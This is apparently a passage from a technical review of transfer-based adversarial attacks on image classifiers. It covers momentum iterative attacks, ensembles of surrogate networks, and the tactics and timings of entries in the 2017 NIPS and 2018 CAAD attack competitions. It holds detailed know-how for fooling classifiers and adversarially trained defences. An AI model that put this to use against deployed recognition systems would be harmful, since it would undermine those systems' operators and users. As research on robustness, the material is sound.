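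Close rivals also explain why Liu's networks often made the same mistake under untargeted attack. When two networks both mislabeled an image computed on VGG-16, they gave it the same wrong label in 13 to 40 percent of cases, out of 999 possible wrong labels. In the anemone-fish plane, the first wrong label along the gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets. Some of the agreement came from labels that networks tend to give any noisy picture, such as "jigsaw puzzle", which made up 7 to 15 percent of each network's errors. But two networks that each gave that label independently 15 percent of the time would both give it only about 2 percent of the time.

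Dilution can't be the whole explanation. If the unseen model received the same push toward the target class at reduced strength, a stronger perturbation should have moved the class up its ranking, but in Liu's test a third more distortion didn't change even the top-five rate. The push must mostly fail to move the image toward the target class on the unseen model. Farther from the anemone fish image, the five networks' labels differed, even between ResNets. That seems natural, because every network is trained to label pictures like this one as anemone fish, which fixes roughly where that region has to be but not which wrong label a heavily altered anemone fish gets.

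*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) notes that the gap between untargeted and targeted transfer seems to contradict any explanation of transfer based on similar decision boundaries, since networks with the same boundaries would give the same labels. There is no contradiction if the boundaries are most similar around the correct class and less similar between the wrong ones.

Liu's team offered another, less convincing explanation. None of the five networks gave more than 21 different labels in the plane, about 2 percent of the 1,000 classes, so most target classes were absent from it. This helps to explain why a one-step attack, which searches along a single line, can't reach a target class, but not why a target class reached on one network fails to transfer to another. The iterative attack succeeded on every image, so the surrogate must always have had a region for the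 target class nearby.

*Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) estimates how many such regions there are. Fort found single perturbations, larger than the usual limits, that changed about 160 pictures at once, each to a label chosen in advance. If a random perturbation moves a picture into a given class about once in 1,000 tries, doing this for n pictures together requires around 1,000ⁿ regions near each picture. Fort estimates their number at 10 to a power on the order of 100. An attack on a single surrogate can therefore enter the target class in a vast number of places, and another network may not assign most of them to that class.

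An ensemble attack limits that choice to points that several networks classify the same way. Liu's team drew a second plane through the anemone fish image, this time along a targeted perturbation computed on every network except ResNet-101. The target-class regions of the four surrogates overlapped and had nearly the same center. ResNet-101 also had a region there, but it was much smaller. This roughly fits the matching rates, which suggest that when four networks assign the same label, a fifth is more likely to assign it too, though this is far from certain.

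Results differ somewhat on data sets with few classes. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) attacked networks trained on three data sets of ten classes each. When an image fooled two networks, they usually gave it the same wrong label, as expected when there are only nine wrong labels and the networks' class boundaries are more similar. But even networks with the same design and starting weights sometimes gave different wrong labels, at a rate of around 20 percent for one-step targeted attacks on one data set, and larger perturbations didn't reduce this. Waseda's team attributes these differences to patterns that are invisible to people but useful for classification. An adversarial image may contain some patterns typical of dogs and others typical of frogs, and two networks may weigh them differently.

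### Eighteen networks

Five networks, three of them from one family, are a narrow basis for a general rule. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison with 1,000 pictures and 18 ImageNet networks from seven families, which gives 306 pairs of surrogate and unseen model. They drew target classes at random and counted a targeted attack as successful if the target class reached the unseen model's top five predictions. Untargeted attacks still transferred far better.

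Their perturbation limits were very large. The main results for I-FGSM use ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 on a scale from 0 to 255, and noise alone must have caused many of the untargeted errors. The gap also appeared at ε = 0.1, or about 26. With the step size set to ε/T, fewer iterations usually transferred better, as Kurakin's team had found.

VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the best surrogates for both untargeted and targeted attacks, whichever algorithm computed the images. Images from most of the other networks transferred well only within the same family. For example, untargeted I-FGSM images transferred almost 100 percent of the time between ResNets of different depths, but much less often to other designs. Su's team suggested that the other designs grew out of VGG's plain layers, but they didn't test this.

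The advantage doesn't extend to every VGG network. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used versions with batch normalization, an operation that rescales the signals between layers, and a limit of ε = 15. Iterative images computed on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-101 only 11 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for images computed on DenseNet-121. Transfer also depended on direction, since images from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 in 59 percent of cases, while images from VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 in 16 percent. Because the similarity between two models' boundaries is the same in both directions, it can't be the only thing that makes a good surrogate.

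Wu's team used five iterations with a step size of 5, much larger than ε/T. The iterative attack transferred better than FGSM in most surrogate-target pairs, except from VGG networks to ResNets and DenseNets. The effect of iterating therefore changed with the surrogate, even with the same step size and number of steps.

Deeper models are not consistently better or worse surrogates either. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that VGG-16 was a better surrogate for attacking commercial image services than the shallower VGG-11 and VGG-13 or the deeper VGG-19.

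How a surrogate was trained can matter more than its design. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained to resist very small perturbations. Both attacks used the same loss, 300 iterations and ε = 16. VGG-16 assigned the target class to 9.6 percent of the targeted images from the ordinary network and 59.4 percent of those from the slightly robust one. Training the surrogate to be much more robust lowered the rates again on ordinary unseen networks. Springer's team suspects that a highly robust surrogate does not use many of the fragile patterns those networks rely on, so an attack computed on it leaves those patterns unchanged.

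## 2017: momentum keeps transfer from falling as iterations grow

At the start of 2017, an attacker with one surrogate could nearly always fool it with I-FGSM, but FGSM did better on unseen models. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Discovering Adversarial Examples with Momentum*, the first draft of *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, proposed a slightly modified I-FGSM that did well on both the surrogate and unseen models. It follows a running sum of all the gradients so far instead of only the newest one. It needs no extra gradient evaluations, and the team used it to win both attack tracks of the 2017 contest.

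### Adding up the gradients

The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, or MI-FGSM, starts with x₀ = x and g₀ = 0 and repeats two lines T times:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The fraction in the first line is the new gradient divided by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Dong's team noticed that the gradient's size varies between iterations, so without this division one large gradient could outweigh several small ones. The attack then multiplies the old sum, g, by the decay factor μ (mu) and adds the fraction to it. The second line is the I-FGSM step with the new sum in place of the gradient. The step size is α = ε/T, so T steps cannot exceed the perturbation limit.

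When the decay factor μ is 0, the attack uses only the current gradient and is the same as I-FGSM. When μ is 1, it gives all gradients so far equal weight. With μ = 2 and ten iterations, the first gradient has a weight of 512 in the final sum and the other nine have a combined weight of 511, so the attack mostly keeps going in the direction FGSM would take. Raising μ from 0 therefore moves the attack from I-FGSM towards FGSM. Dong's team tried values from 0 to 2 on Inception v3, and transfer to three other networks peaked at around 1. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) repeated the test in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and unseen models that included newer designs, and found that 1.0 or 1.2 worked best.

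The two-coordinate example from the section on 2014 to 2016 shows what the sum does. The surrogate's loss was a + 0.5b − 1.5ab, the unseen model's was a + 0.5b, and an attack had to bring a model's loss above 1 to fool it. With eight iterations and α = ε/T = 0.125, coordinate a rises at every step under both attacks and ends at 1. Coordinate b behaves differently:

| Step | Normalized gradient for b (momentum) | Running sum for b | b with momentum | b with I-FGSM |
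|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | −0.13 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −0.50 | 0.15 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 6 | −0.88 | −0.72 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.71 | −1.44 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 8 | −0.65 | −2.09 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The gradient for b turns negative at step 4, and I-FGSM reverses immediately. The momentum attack reverses two steps later because its sum still includes three positive gradients. The momentum attack ends at (1, 0.25) and fools the unseen model, whose loss there is 1.125. I-FGSM ends at (1, −0.25), where the unseen model's loss is only 0.875.

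The example understates how well momentum attacks do on the surrogate. Its momentum attack fails there because no point in the square fools both models, whereas real momentum attacks fool the surrogate almost every time. In the example, momentum also only delays the turn, and b would go negative with enough further steps.

### One surrogate, ten iterations

For their main experiment, Dong and colleagues chose 1,000 ImageNet pictures that all seven of their networks labeled correctly. Four of the networks were ordinary: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 (a hybrid of the two families) and a 152-layer ResNet. The other three were adversarially trained using Tramèr and colleagues' method, which uses adversarial images computed on other networks. The attacks were untargeted, with ε = 16, ten iterations and μ = 1.

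FGSM fooled the surrogate, Inception v3, on 72.3 percent of the images, and I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both fooled it on 100 percent. On the unseen Inception v4, the rates were 28.2 percent for FGSM, 22.8 percent for I-FGSM and 48.8 percent for MI-FGSM. Momentum more than doubled I-FGSM's transfer rate for this pair of networks and most of the others.

The team then varied the number of iterations from 1 to 10. With one iteration both attacks are FGSM, so both success-rate curves for Inception v4 start at 28.2 percent. I-FGSM's curve gradually falls to 22.8 percent, while MI-FGSM's stays high and ends at 48.8 percent. The two curves coincide on the surrogate, so a difference in white-box success can't explain the difference in transfer.

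The first draft plotted the curves up to 20 iterations, using eight surrogates, four of them adversarially trained, and two unseen networks. The table gives the unseen networks' error rates, which presumably include some images they would have misclassified without any attack.

| Iterations | VGG-16, I-FGSM | VGG-16, MI-FGSM | DenseNet, I-FGSM | DenseNet, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (FGSM) | 61.6% | 61.6% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
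| 4 | 59.5% | 74.0% | 63.9% | 76.1% |
| 8 | 52.4% | 75.9% | 57.0% | 80.1% |
| 12 | 47.1% | 76.6% | 51.9% | 81.8% |
| 16 | 44.4% | 77.2% | 48.6% | 82.0% |
| 20 | 42.8% | 77.9% | 46.2% | 82.9% |

Most of the gain from momentum comes in the first four iterations. After that, five times as much computation adds only 4 to 7 points.

Later tests with a single surrogate are less favorable to momentum. *The Power of Decaying Steps* attacked ResNet-50 and tested the images on Inception v3. I-FGSM's transfer rate fell from 37.1 percent at two iterations to 15.5 percent at 20, and MI-FGSM's also fell, though less steeply. For the same pair of networks, *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that MI-FGSM's rate fell from 34.5 percent at 10 iterations to 30.4 percent at 300. Momentum seems to limit the loss of transfer as iterations increase, but few of the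 extra iterations improve transfer.

Comparing the attacks at ten iterations also somewhat overstates the benefit of momentum, because I-FGSM transfers best with fewer iterations. In tests by Zhang, Yao and Wang, I-FGSM fooled unseen models 36.1 percent of the time on average with the usual ten iterations and 51.6 percent with its best settings. MI-FGSM's rates were 55.6 and 56.7 percent. Momentum therefore adds about 5 percentage points when both attacks are tuned, compared with almost 20 at the default settings.

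MI-FGSM's advantage over FGSM has also shrunk. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM has an average success rate of 33.1 percent across the twelve other models and defences, compared with 28.7 percent for FGSM. On ViT, a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, MI-FGSM reaches 14.5 percent and FGSM 11.9 percent.

### Why momentum might help

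Dong's team argued that plain iterative attacks get stuck in holes like the one Liu and colleagues had found near the anemone fish picture, where only VGG-16 was wrong. They said momentum improves transfer by keeping the updates in a steadier direction, which carries the image past such holes. As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between successive updates on Inception v3, averaged over 1,000 images, and found it was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM.

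Some of that difference follows from the algorithm. With μ = 1, the sum after six iterations is the previous sum of five gradients plus one new gradient. Even if all six gradients were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two sums would be √(5/6), or about 0.91. The measurement confirms that the updates are steadier, but it doesn't show that the plain attack's images ended up in holes or that the momentum attack's images avoided them.

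The team also offered a simpler explanation, that steadier updates make the total perturbation larger because fewer pixel values move back and forth and end up short of the limit. It did not separate this effect from the first. Zhang, Benz and colleagues later found that perturbation size correlates with transfer but isn't the only factor.

An appendix to the paper provides evidence on the hole explanation by repeating the single-surrogate experiment with a limit on the overall size of the perturbation (its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead of on each value. Averaged over the 12 pairs of ordinary networks, the one-step and plain iterative attacks each fooled the unseen model about 42 percent of the time, and the momentum attack did so 68 percent of the time. Iterating did not reduce transfer on average under this limit, so momentum must do more than repair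 the damage that iterating causes. The size explanation remains possible, because ten short steps that change direction still end short of an L2 limit.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) gives a different explanation, based on interactions between pixel changes. Two changes interact if their joint effect on the loss differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the two-coordinate example, the term −1.5ab makes them interact. The paper proves that perturbations made with momentum have smaller interactions than those made by a plain multi-step attack. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) extends the result to eleven other methods.

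The core of the argument is a short calculation. Let g be the gradient at the original picture and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. After t − 1 small steps along the gradient, the newest gradient is roughly

g + α(t − 1)Hg

and a plain attack follows it. The average of all t gradients so far is roughly

g + α · ((t − 1)/2) · Hg

so curvature has only half as much influence on an attack that follows the average. If the surrogate's curvature is more peculiar to it than its initial gradient is, the averaged direction should transfer better. The finding that the surrogate's and the unseen model's gradients may drift further apart after the first few iterations of I-FGSM points the same way. The proof, however, covers attacks that add up the gradients themselves, whereas MI-FGSM steps by their signs, and it relies on an approximation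 that is good only near the original picture.

### Averaging logits, probabilities or losses

An attack that uses K surrogates has to combine their outputs into one loss, and Dong and colleagues compared doing this at three points in the computation. Surrogate k has logits l_k, which the softmax function turns into probabilities p_k. Its weight is w_k, normally 1/K.

- Logits: J = −log of the correct label's probability in softmax(Σ w_k l_k)
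- Probabilities: J = −log( Σ w_k p_k(y|x) ), the method of Liu and colleagues
- Losses: J = Σ w_k · (−log p_k(y|x))

Averaging losses, probabilities or logits takes the same number of gradient evaluations, but the three methods weight the surrogates differently. If the attack averages losses, the weight of surrogate k is proportional to 1 − p_k(y|x), the probability it assigns to wrong labels. Suppose one surrogate still assigns the correct label a probability of 99 percent and another assigns it 20 percent. The factors are 0.01 and 0.8, so the surrogate that the attack has already fooled gets 80 times as much weight as the one it still has to fool. If the attack averages probabilities, the factor is p_k(1 − p_k) and the ratio is about 16. If it averages logits, both surrogates have the same factor, so neither dominates because of its current prediction.

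Dong's team used each method to attack three of the four ordinary networks at a time, then tested the images on the fourth. The iterative attacks ran for ten iterations. The table gives the transfer rates.

| Unseen network | FGSM, logits | I-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, probabilities | MI-FGSM, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
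| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Averaging logits gave the best transfer in every row, for FGSM and I-FGSM as well as MI-FGSM. Zhang, Yao and Wang found the same ranking with four other surrogates and four unseen models, two of them transformers. Averaging logits reached 82.3 percent, compared with 72 to 74 percent for the other two methods. Attacking the surrogates one after another did better still, at 85.2 percent. Zhang, Yao and Wang argue that averaging logits works by producing a stronger gradient, but the attack discards the gradient's overall length when it normalizes and takes signs. The balance between the surrogates' contributions to the gradient seems a better explanation.

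In the table, I-FGSM also transferred better than FGSM to all four unseen networks, even without momentum. Liu and colleagues had found the same with four surrogates. But in the first draft's experiment, I-FGSM used eight surrogates and still transferred worse than FGSM to both unseen networks by the twelfth iteration. The unseen networks in that experiment came from families not represented among the surrogates, while three of the four networks in the table are closely related. Half of the eight surrogates were also adversarially trained, and attacks built on those may transfer poorly to an ordinary network.

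Adversarially trained networks were much harder to fool when the attack had no access to them. Dong's team attacked six of the seven networks for 20 iterations, holding out one adversarially trained network each time. MI-FGSM fooled the two held-out Inception v3 versions on 37.6 and 40.3 percent of the pictures and the Inception-ResNet v2 version on 23.3 percent. I-FGSM fooled the same networks on 18.6, 18.7 and 9.9 percent. These rates were low even though two of the six surrogates had been adversarially trained in the same way as the held-out network.

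Targeted attacks transferred less well. The team raised the limit to ε = 48, three times the usual value, and again attacked six networks for 20 iterations. Both iterative attacks reached the target class on the surrogates more than 99 percent of the time. On unseen ordinary networks, MI-FGSM reached it for 11 to 18 percent of the images and I-FGSM for 3 to 9 percent. On unseen adversarially trained networks, both attacks reached it for less than 1 percent.

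### The image as the thing trained

Dong and colleagues ended their paper with the training analogy, in which transfer corresponds to generalization, a network's success on examples it hasn't seen. Networks usually generalize better when trained with momentum or on more data, so the team found it reasonable that momentum and additional surrogates help an attack. They expected other training techniques to help too.

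The claim about surrogates is well supported. MI-FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 48.8 percent of the images with one surrogate and on 81.2 percent with three. The three-surrogate attack used 30 gradient evaluations per image instead of 10, but success rates changed little in longer runs, so 30 iterations on one surrogate are unlikely to have come close to 81.2 percent.

The part about momentum is weaker. In training, momentum is mainly used to reach a low loss faster, but MI-FGSM succeeded no more often than I-FGSM on the surrogate. Both rates were at or near 100 percent, which could hide a difference in the loss. Wang and colleagues do list faster convergence among the properties that go with better transfer.

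*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) gives the analogy some theoretical support. It finds that the error of a transfer attack has a similar mathematical form to the generalization error of a trained network, and suggests that the analogy may therefore be valid. If it is, learning theory predicts that attackers should benefit from using more surrogates, and from using more diverse and less complex ones.

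## 2017: how competition teams spent 500 seconds per 100 images

Dong's team computed its published results on networks it had chosen, with no time limit. The 2017 contest it won was a harder test because other teams had built the target networks to resist attack. Each attacking team also had to decide how many surrogates to attack, and for how many iterations, within the time limit.

Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, organized the contest for NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The contest ran from July 4 to October 1 and offered no prize money, according to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017). Its three tracks were untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs rather than images, and the organizers ran the attacks against the defences. Attacking teams couldn't inspect or query the defences, so they had to rely on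 transfer or guess which networks the defenders would use.

### Rules and penalties

Kurakin and colleagues collected images that had never appeared in a public data set, labeled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave the teams 1,000 of these images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final round. They split the 5,000 into batches of 100 and drew a perturbation limit for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. If an attack changed a pixel value by more than the limit, the organizers' software reduced the change to the limit.

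An untargeted attack earned one point each time a defence mislabeled one of its images. A targeted attack earned one only if the defence gave the target class. The score was

score = points / (number of defences × number of images)

which is the attack's average success rate over all the defences. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. A defence counted only if it processed every image, and the published points imply that 105 did. The winning untargeted attack had 410,363 points and a score of 0.7816, so the maximum was 525,000, or 105 × 5,000.

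Each program had 500 seconds per batch, including the time to load its networks. *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018), a paper about a follow-up contest, gives the hardware as a machine with 24 gigabytes of memory and an Nvidia Tesla K80, a data-center graphics processor. When the time ran out, the organizers' software stopped the program and gave it the next batch, and unfinished images earned no points.

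Exceeding the 500-second limit could easily decide the ranking. At its average success rate, the winner would have lost about 8,200 points on a batch with no finished images. It led the second team by 2,514, so one such batch would have dropped it to fourth place. Some teams still came very close to the limit. The third-placed untargeted entry had a median time of 497 seconds per batch.

### The scores

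The table lists the top five entries in each attack track and the organizers' best baseline. The worst-case score is an attack's lowest success rate against any defence. Times are medians per batch of 100 images, and a dash means the team wasn't in the top five of that track.

| Team | Untargeted score | Worst case | Time | Targeted score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (Dong's team) | 0.782 | 0.136 | 423 s | 0.402 | 392 s |
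| Sangxia | 0.777 | 0.341 | 421 s | 0.369 | 414 s |
| Stanford & Sun | 0.774 | 0.272 | 497 s | – | – |
| iwiwi | 0.769 | 0.135 | 76 s | – | – |
| toshi_k | 0.756 | 0.332 | 448 s | – | – |
| FatFingers | – | – | – | 0.368 | 493 s |
| Anil Thomas | – | – | – | 0.365 | 495 s |
| WNP | – | – | – | 0.348 | 487 s |
| Best baseline | 0.346 | 0.017 | 17 s | 0.200 | 127 s |

The best untargeted baseline was FGSM, and the best targeted baseline was a plain iterative attack with 20 iterations. The winning attacks scored roughly twice as high as these baselines. The untargeted scores include images that a defence would have mislabeled without any attack. Some of the 105 defences were presumably poor, so even FGSM scored a fair number of points.

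Success rates varied widely between defences, which the averages don't show. TSAIL's untargeted attack fooled one defence on only 13.6 percent of the images, whereas Sangxia's fooled every defence on at least 34.1 percent. Sangxia lost by half a percentage point on the average, but would have won if attacks had been ranked by their worst result against any defence. A different set of defences could well have reversed the order.

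In the targeted track, every attack had a worst-case score of 0, because at least one defence never gave the target class on any of the 5,000 images. The winning attack's score of 0.402 is an average over 105 defences, so it is not necessarily the success rate on a typical defence. The attack could have reached that score by succeeding on every image against about 42 defences and on none against the rest. The real distribution was surely less extreme, but the way the winners chose their surrogates suggests that it leaned in that direction.

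### What the winners bought with the time

TSAIL used the momentum attack in both tracks and averaged the surrogates' logits. Dong and colleagues give the number of models and iterations for each entry, which determine the compute it used with one copy of the image (N = 1).

| Entry | Perturbation limits | Surrogates (K) | Iterations (T) | Gradient evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 4 to 16 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
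| Targeted, small limit | below 8 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Targeted, larger limit | 8 and above | 5 | 20 | 100 |

The eight surrogates in the untargeted entry were four ordinary networks and four adversarially trained ones. Seven of them had equal weight and the eighth, an early adversarially trained Inception v3, had a quarter of that. (The team's paper lists a 152-layer ResNet among the eight, while the organizers' report lists one with 101 layers.)

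The untargeted entry needed 80 gradient evaluations per image, or 8,000 per batch of 100. Its median time was 423 seconds per batch, or about 53 milliseconds per evaluation. In the final round, the only perturbation limit below 8 was 4, so about three quarters of the targeted batches used five models and 20 iterations. Those batches needed 10,000 evaluations each, so a median time of 392 seconds works out to about 39 milliseconds per evaluation.

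Loading the networks accounts for little of this. The FGSM baseline, which needs one evaluation per image, took 17 seconds per batch in total. Subtracting 17 seconds from the winners' times lowers the estimates to about 51 and 38 milliseconds, although eight networks must take longer to load than one. As a rough cross-check, if both baselines used the same network, the targeted baseline's 19 additional iterations took 110 seconds, or 58 milliseconds per evaluation.

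The targeted entry's evaluations took less time because its networks were smaller on average. Four of its five surrogates were versions of Inception v3, compared with four of the eight in the untargeted entry, whose other four were larger. If all versions of Inception v3 take the same time per evaluation, and all the larger networks take the same longer time, the two medians imply about 30 milliseconds for a version of Inception v3 and 76 for a larger network.

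The two surrogates for small limits were one Inception v3 and one larger network, the same half-and-half mix as in the set of eight. Running two models for 40 iterations should therefore have taken about as long as running eight models for ten. The team used nearly the same amount of computation per image in both tracks, but divided it differently between models and iterations.

Software affected the running time too. *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017* (toshi-k) describes the fifth-placed untargeted entry as an iterative attack on two versions of Inception v3 and one larger network. It ran 15 iterations "to finish attacking in time", or 45 evaluations per image. Its median time was 448 seconds per batch, so each evaluation took about 100 milliseconds, roughly twice as long as in the winning entry. At the speeds estimated for the winners' networks, the batch would have taken about 200 seconds.

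### Attacking the networks that defenders would use

The winners chose more iterations for the targeted track because they had given up on transfer there. In a note posted with the code of their targeted entry (dongyp13, *Targeted-Adversarial-Attack*), they wrote that targeted attacks "have little transferability", both in their own experiments and in other teams' entries. They suggested that with 1,000 classes, the boundary between two particular classes may have different properties in different networks. This agrees with what Liu's team saw around its anemone fish picture in 2016.

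FatFingers, the team that came third in the targeted track, tested whether targeted attacks transfer between networks. It attacked single networks for ten iterations on 1,000 images, then tested the resulting images on many other networks. The attacks usually produced the target class on the network they were computed on, even if that network was adversarially trained. On other networks, they lowered accuracy but almost never produced the target class.

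A team could still score points against a defence that contained one of the team's surrogate networks. Such overlap was likely in 2017 because adversarial training on ImageNet took more computing power than most teams had, and the few networks already trained this way were free to download. Several leading defences used these networks. The second-placed defence randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. The fourth-placed defence smoothed each image before passing it to an ensemble of adversarially trained networks.

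According to Sharma and colleagues, the winners chose their surrogates mainly by how likely defenders were to use them, and spent the remaining time on iterations to maximize white-box success. The weights in the larger targeted ensemble fit this account. The ordinary Inception v3 and the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 each had weight 4/11, and three adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 had 1/11 each. For small perturbation limits, the team dropped those three and gave two thirds of the weight to Inception-ResNet v2.

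The team also changed the update for targeted attacks. It divided each new gradient by its standard deviation, then rounded the momentum sum to a whole number and clipped it to between −2 and 2, instead of taking its sign. Each pixel value could then stay the same or move by one or two steps. This gave the attack finer control than the sign alone, which moves nearly every value by the same amount, however weak the evidence for moving it. The team published no comparison of the two versions under the contest's conditions.

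A targeted score in this contest is therefore largely a white-box success rate on networks with unknown preprocessing. Untargeted scores combine transfer and white-box success, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

### Leaving out models that are already fooled

Sangxia Huang of Sony Mobile, who entered alone as Sangxia, came second in both attack tracks with an iterative attack on seven networks. Huang noticed that untargeted attacks on ordinary networks usually succeed within three or four iterations, while adversarially trained networks take longer. Once fooled, the ordinary networks contributed little to later iterations. Huang therefore chose the step size and the networks to include for each iteration in advance, and tuned this schedule by trial and error on the development images.

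For each gradient step, Huang's untargeted attack also made a few copies of the image, each with added noise and a small random change of perspective, and averaged their gradients. The rules withheld the correct labels from attackers, so the attack pushed the image away from the label that a classifier chosen by Huang gave the clean version.

Huang tested the attack on 18,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16. Its success rate was 84 to 97 percent on the surrogates for which Huang gives results. On networks the attack had not used, the rate was 91.7 percent for Inception v4 and 62.8 and 58.1 percent for two adversarially trained versions of Inception v3. Dong's momentum attack on six surrogates had fooled its surrogates more often, on over 99 percent of the images, but had fooled the same two adversarially trained networks much less often, on 37.6 and 40.3 percent.

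The comparison isn't exact, because Huang kept pictures that Inception v3 labeled correctly, whereas Dong's team kept only those that all seven of its networks labeled correctly. Some of Huang's successes were therefore pictures that the unseen network would have mislabeled without an attack, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 points. The surrogates don't explain it either, since Dong's set included a network trained in the same way as the unseen one. The random changes to the picture are the most likely cause, because they keep the attack from relying on details that matter only to one network, and only when the picture is aligned in one exact way.

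Huang found that the same changes severely lowered the success of targeted attacks even on the surrogates, where the attack usually produced some other wrong label instead of the target class. The targeted entry therefore did not use them. The attack had only a few dozen iterations and already struggled to reach its target class, and changing the picture each time made this harder.

FatFingers turned the choice of networks into an explicit part of the algorithm. For a targeted attack on M surrogates, the update is

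xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ − α · sign( (1/M) Σ δₜₖ ∇ₓJₖ(xₜ, y_target) ) }

where Jₖ is the loss of surrogate k and δₜₖ is a switch. If δₜₖ is 1, surrogate k contributes to iteration t, and if it is 0, the attack skips that surrogate. The team either fixed the number of iterations for each surrogate beforehand or switched a surrogate off while its loss was small enough.

With the switch, the number of gradient evaluations is the number of surrogates switched on, summed over all iterations, instead of K × T. Suppose an attack has five surrogates and 20 iterations, and the three ordinary networks are switched on for only the first five iterations while the two difficult ones run for all 20. The attack then uses 3 × 5 + 2 × 20 = 55 gradient evaluations instead of 100, and the 45 saved would allow 22 more iterations on the two difficult networks. The saving is smaller if the switch is set during the attack,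 because checking whether a network's loss is still small requires a forward pass.

Leaving out a fooled network may hurt transfer. The image may end up only just inside the target class on that network, so an unseen network with a slightly different boundary may give it another label. This hardly mattered in the 2017 targeted track, where attackers didn't expect transfer. FatFingers didn't publish contest scores with and without the switch, so its third place is weak evidence of how much the switch helped.

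The team also compared two ways of combining surrogates. For the same number of iterations, averaging losses gave higher targeted success than averaging probabilities. Dong's team had found the reverse for untargeted attacks. The difference makes sense because each surrogate's weight in a targeted attack depends on p, the probability it gives the target class, which the attack is trying to raise. The weight is 1 − p when averaging losses and p(1 − p) when averaging probabilities. If one surrogate gives the target class a probability of 90 percent and another gives it 0.01 percent, averaging losses gives the second surrogate ten times the weight of the first, whereas averaging probabilities gives the first about 900 times the weight of the second.

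### Computing before the clock starts

The fourth-placed untargeted entry, iwiwi, took 76 seconds per batch, less than a fifth of the time taken by any other entry in the top five. The team, from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, had trained a neural network to produce the perturbation directly from a clean picture. Akiba, the team leader, describes the training loop in *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition*. The attack network alters a picture, an existing classifier labels it, and backpropagation carries the gradient through the classifier into the attack network, whose weights are updated to make the next picture more damaging.

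The team trained the network against eight classifiers on 128 GPUs. It gave the network 13 outputs, one for each whole-number perturbation limit from 4 to 16. The network also received a gradient from the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, the strongest public defence, so the contest entry needed about one gradient evaluation per image, compared with 80 for the winners.

The 500-second limit covered only the time spent altering the test images, so training did not count. Excluding it is reasonable for an attacker with millions of images, since the training compute per image becomes very small, but for someone altering only 100 images, training on the 128 processors accounts for most of the compute.

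The altered pictures lost fine texture, such as a panda's fur, and gained patterns resembling jigsaw pieces. Many classifiers labelled them "jigsaw puzzle", although the team hadn't chosen that label. Another participant ranked the entries with a method like Google's PageRank, which put iwiwi first. Akiba takes this ranking as evidence that the attack was especially effective against strong defences. But the attack's worst-case score of 0.135 was the lowest in the top five, so at least one defence resisted it well.

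### A tighter limit in 2018

In 2018, the Chinese hacking contest GeekPwn held a successor to the 2017 competition, called the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD). The new rules set the perturbation limit at 32 for every image, double the largest limit in 2017. They allowed 1,000 seconds for 1,000 images, or one second per image instead of five, on a faster Nvidia P100. Sharma, Le and Alzantot won both attack tracks and came third in defence.

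For the untargeted track, the team started from the 2017 winning entry, which no longer fit within the time limit, so they had to remove models or iterations. They kept all eight models and cut the iterations from ten to seven, because untargeted images already transferred well and they thought more models would help more than more iterations. That left 56 gradient evaluations per image, or 56,000 in 1,000 seconds, so each took at most about 18 milliseconds. Their entry came seventh in a development round.

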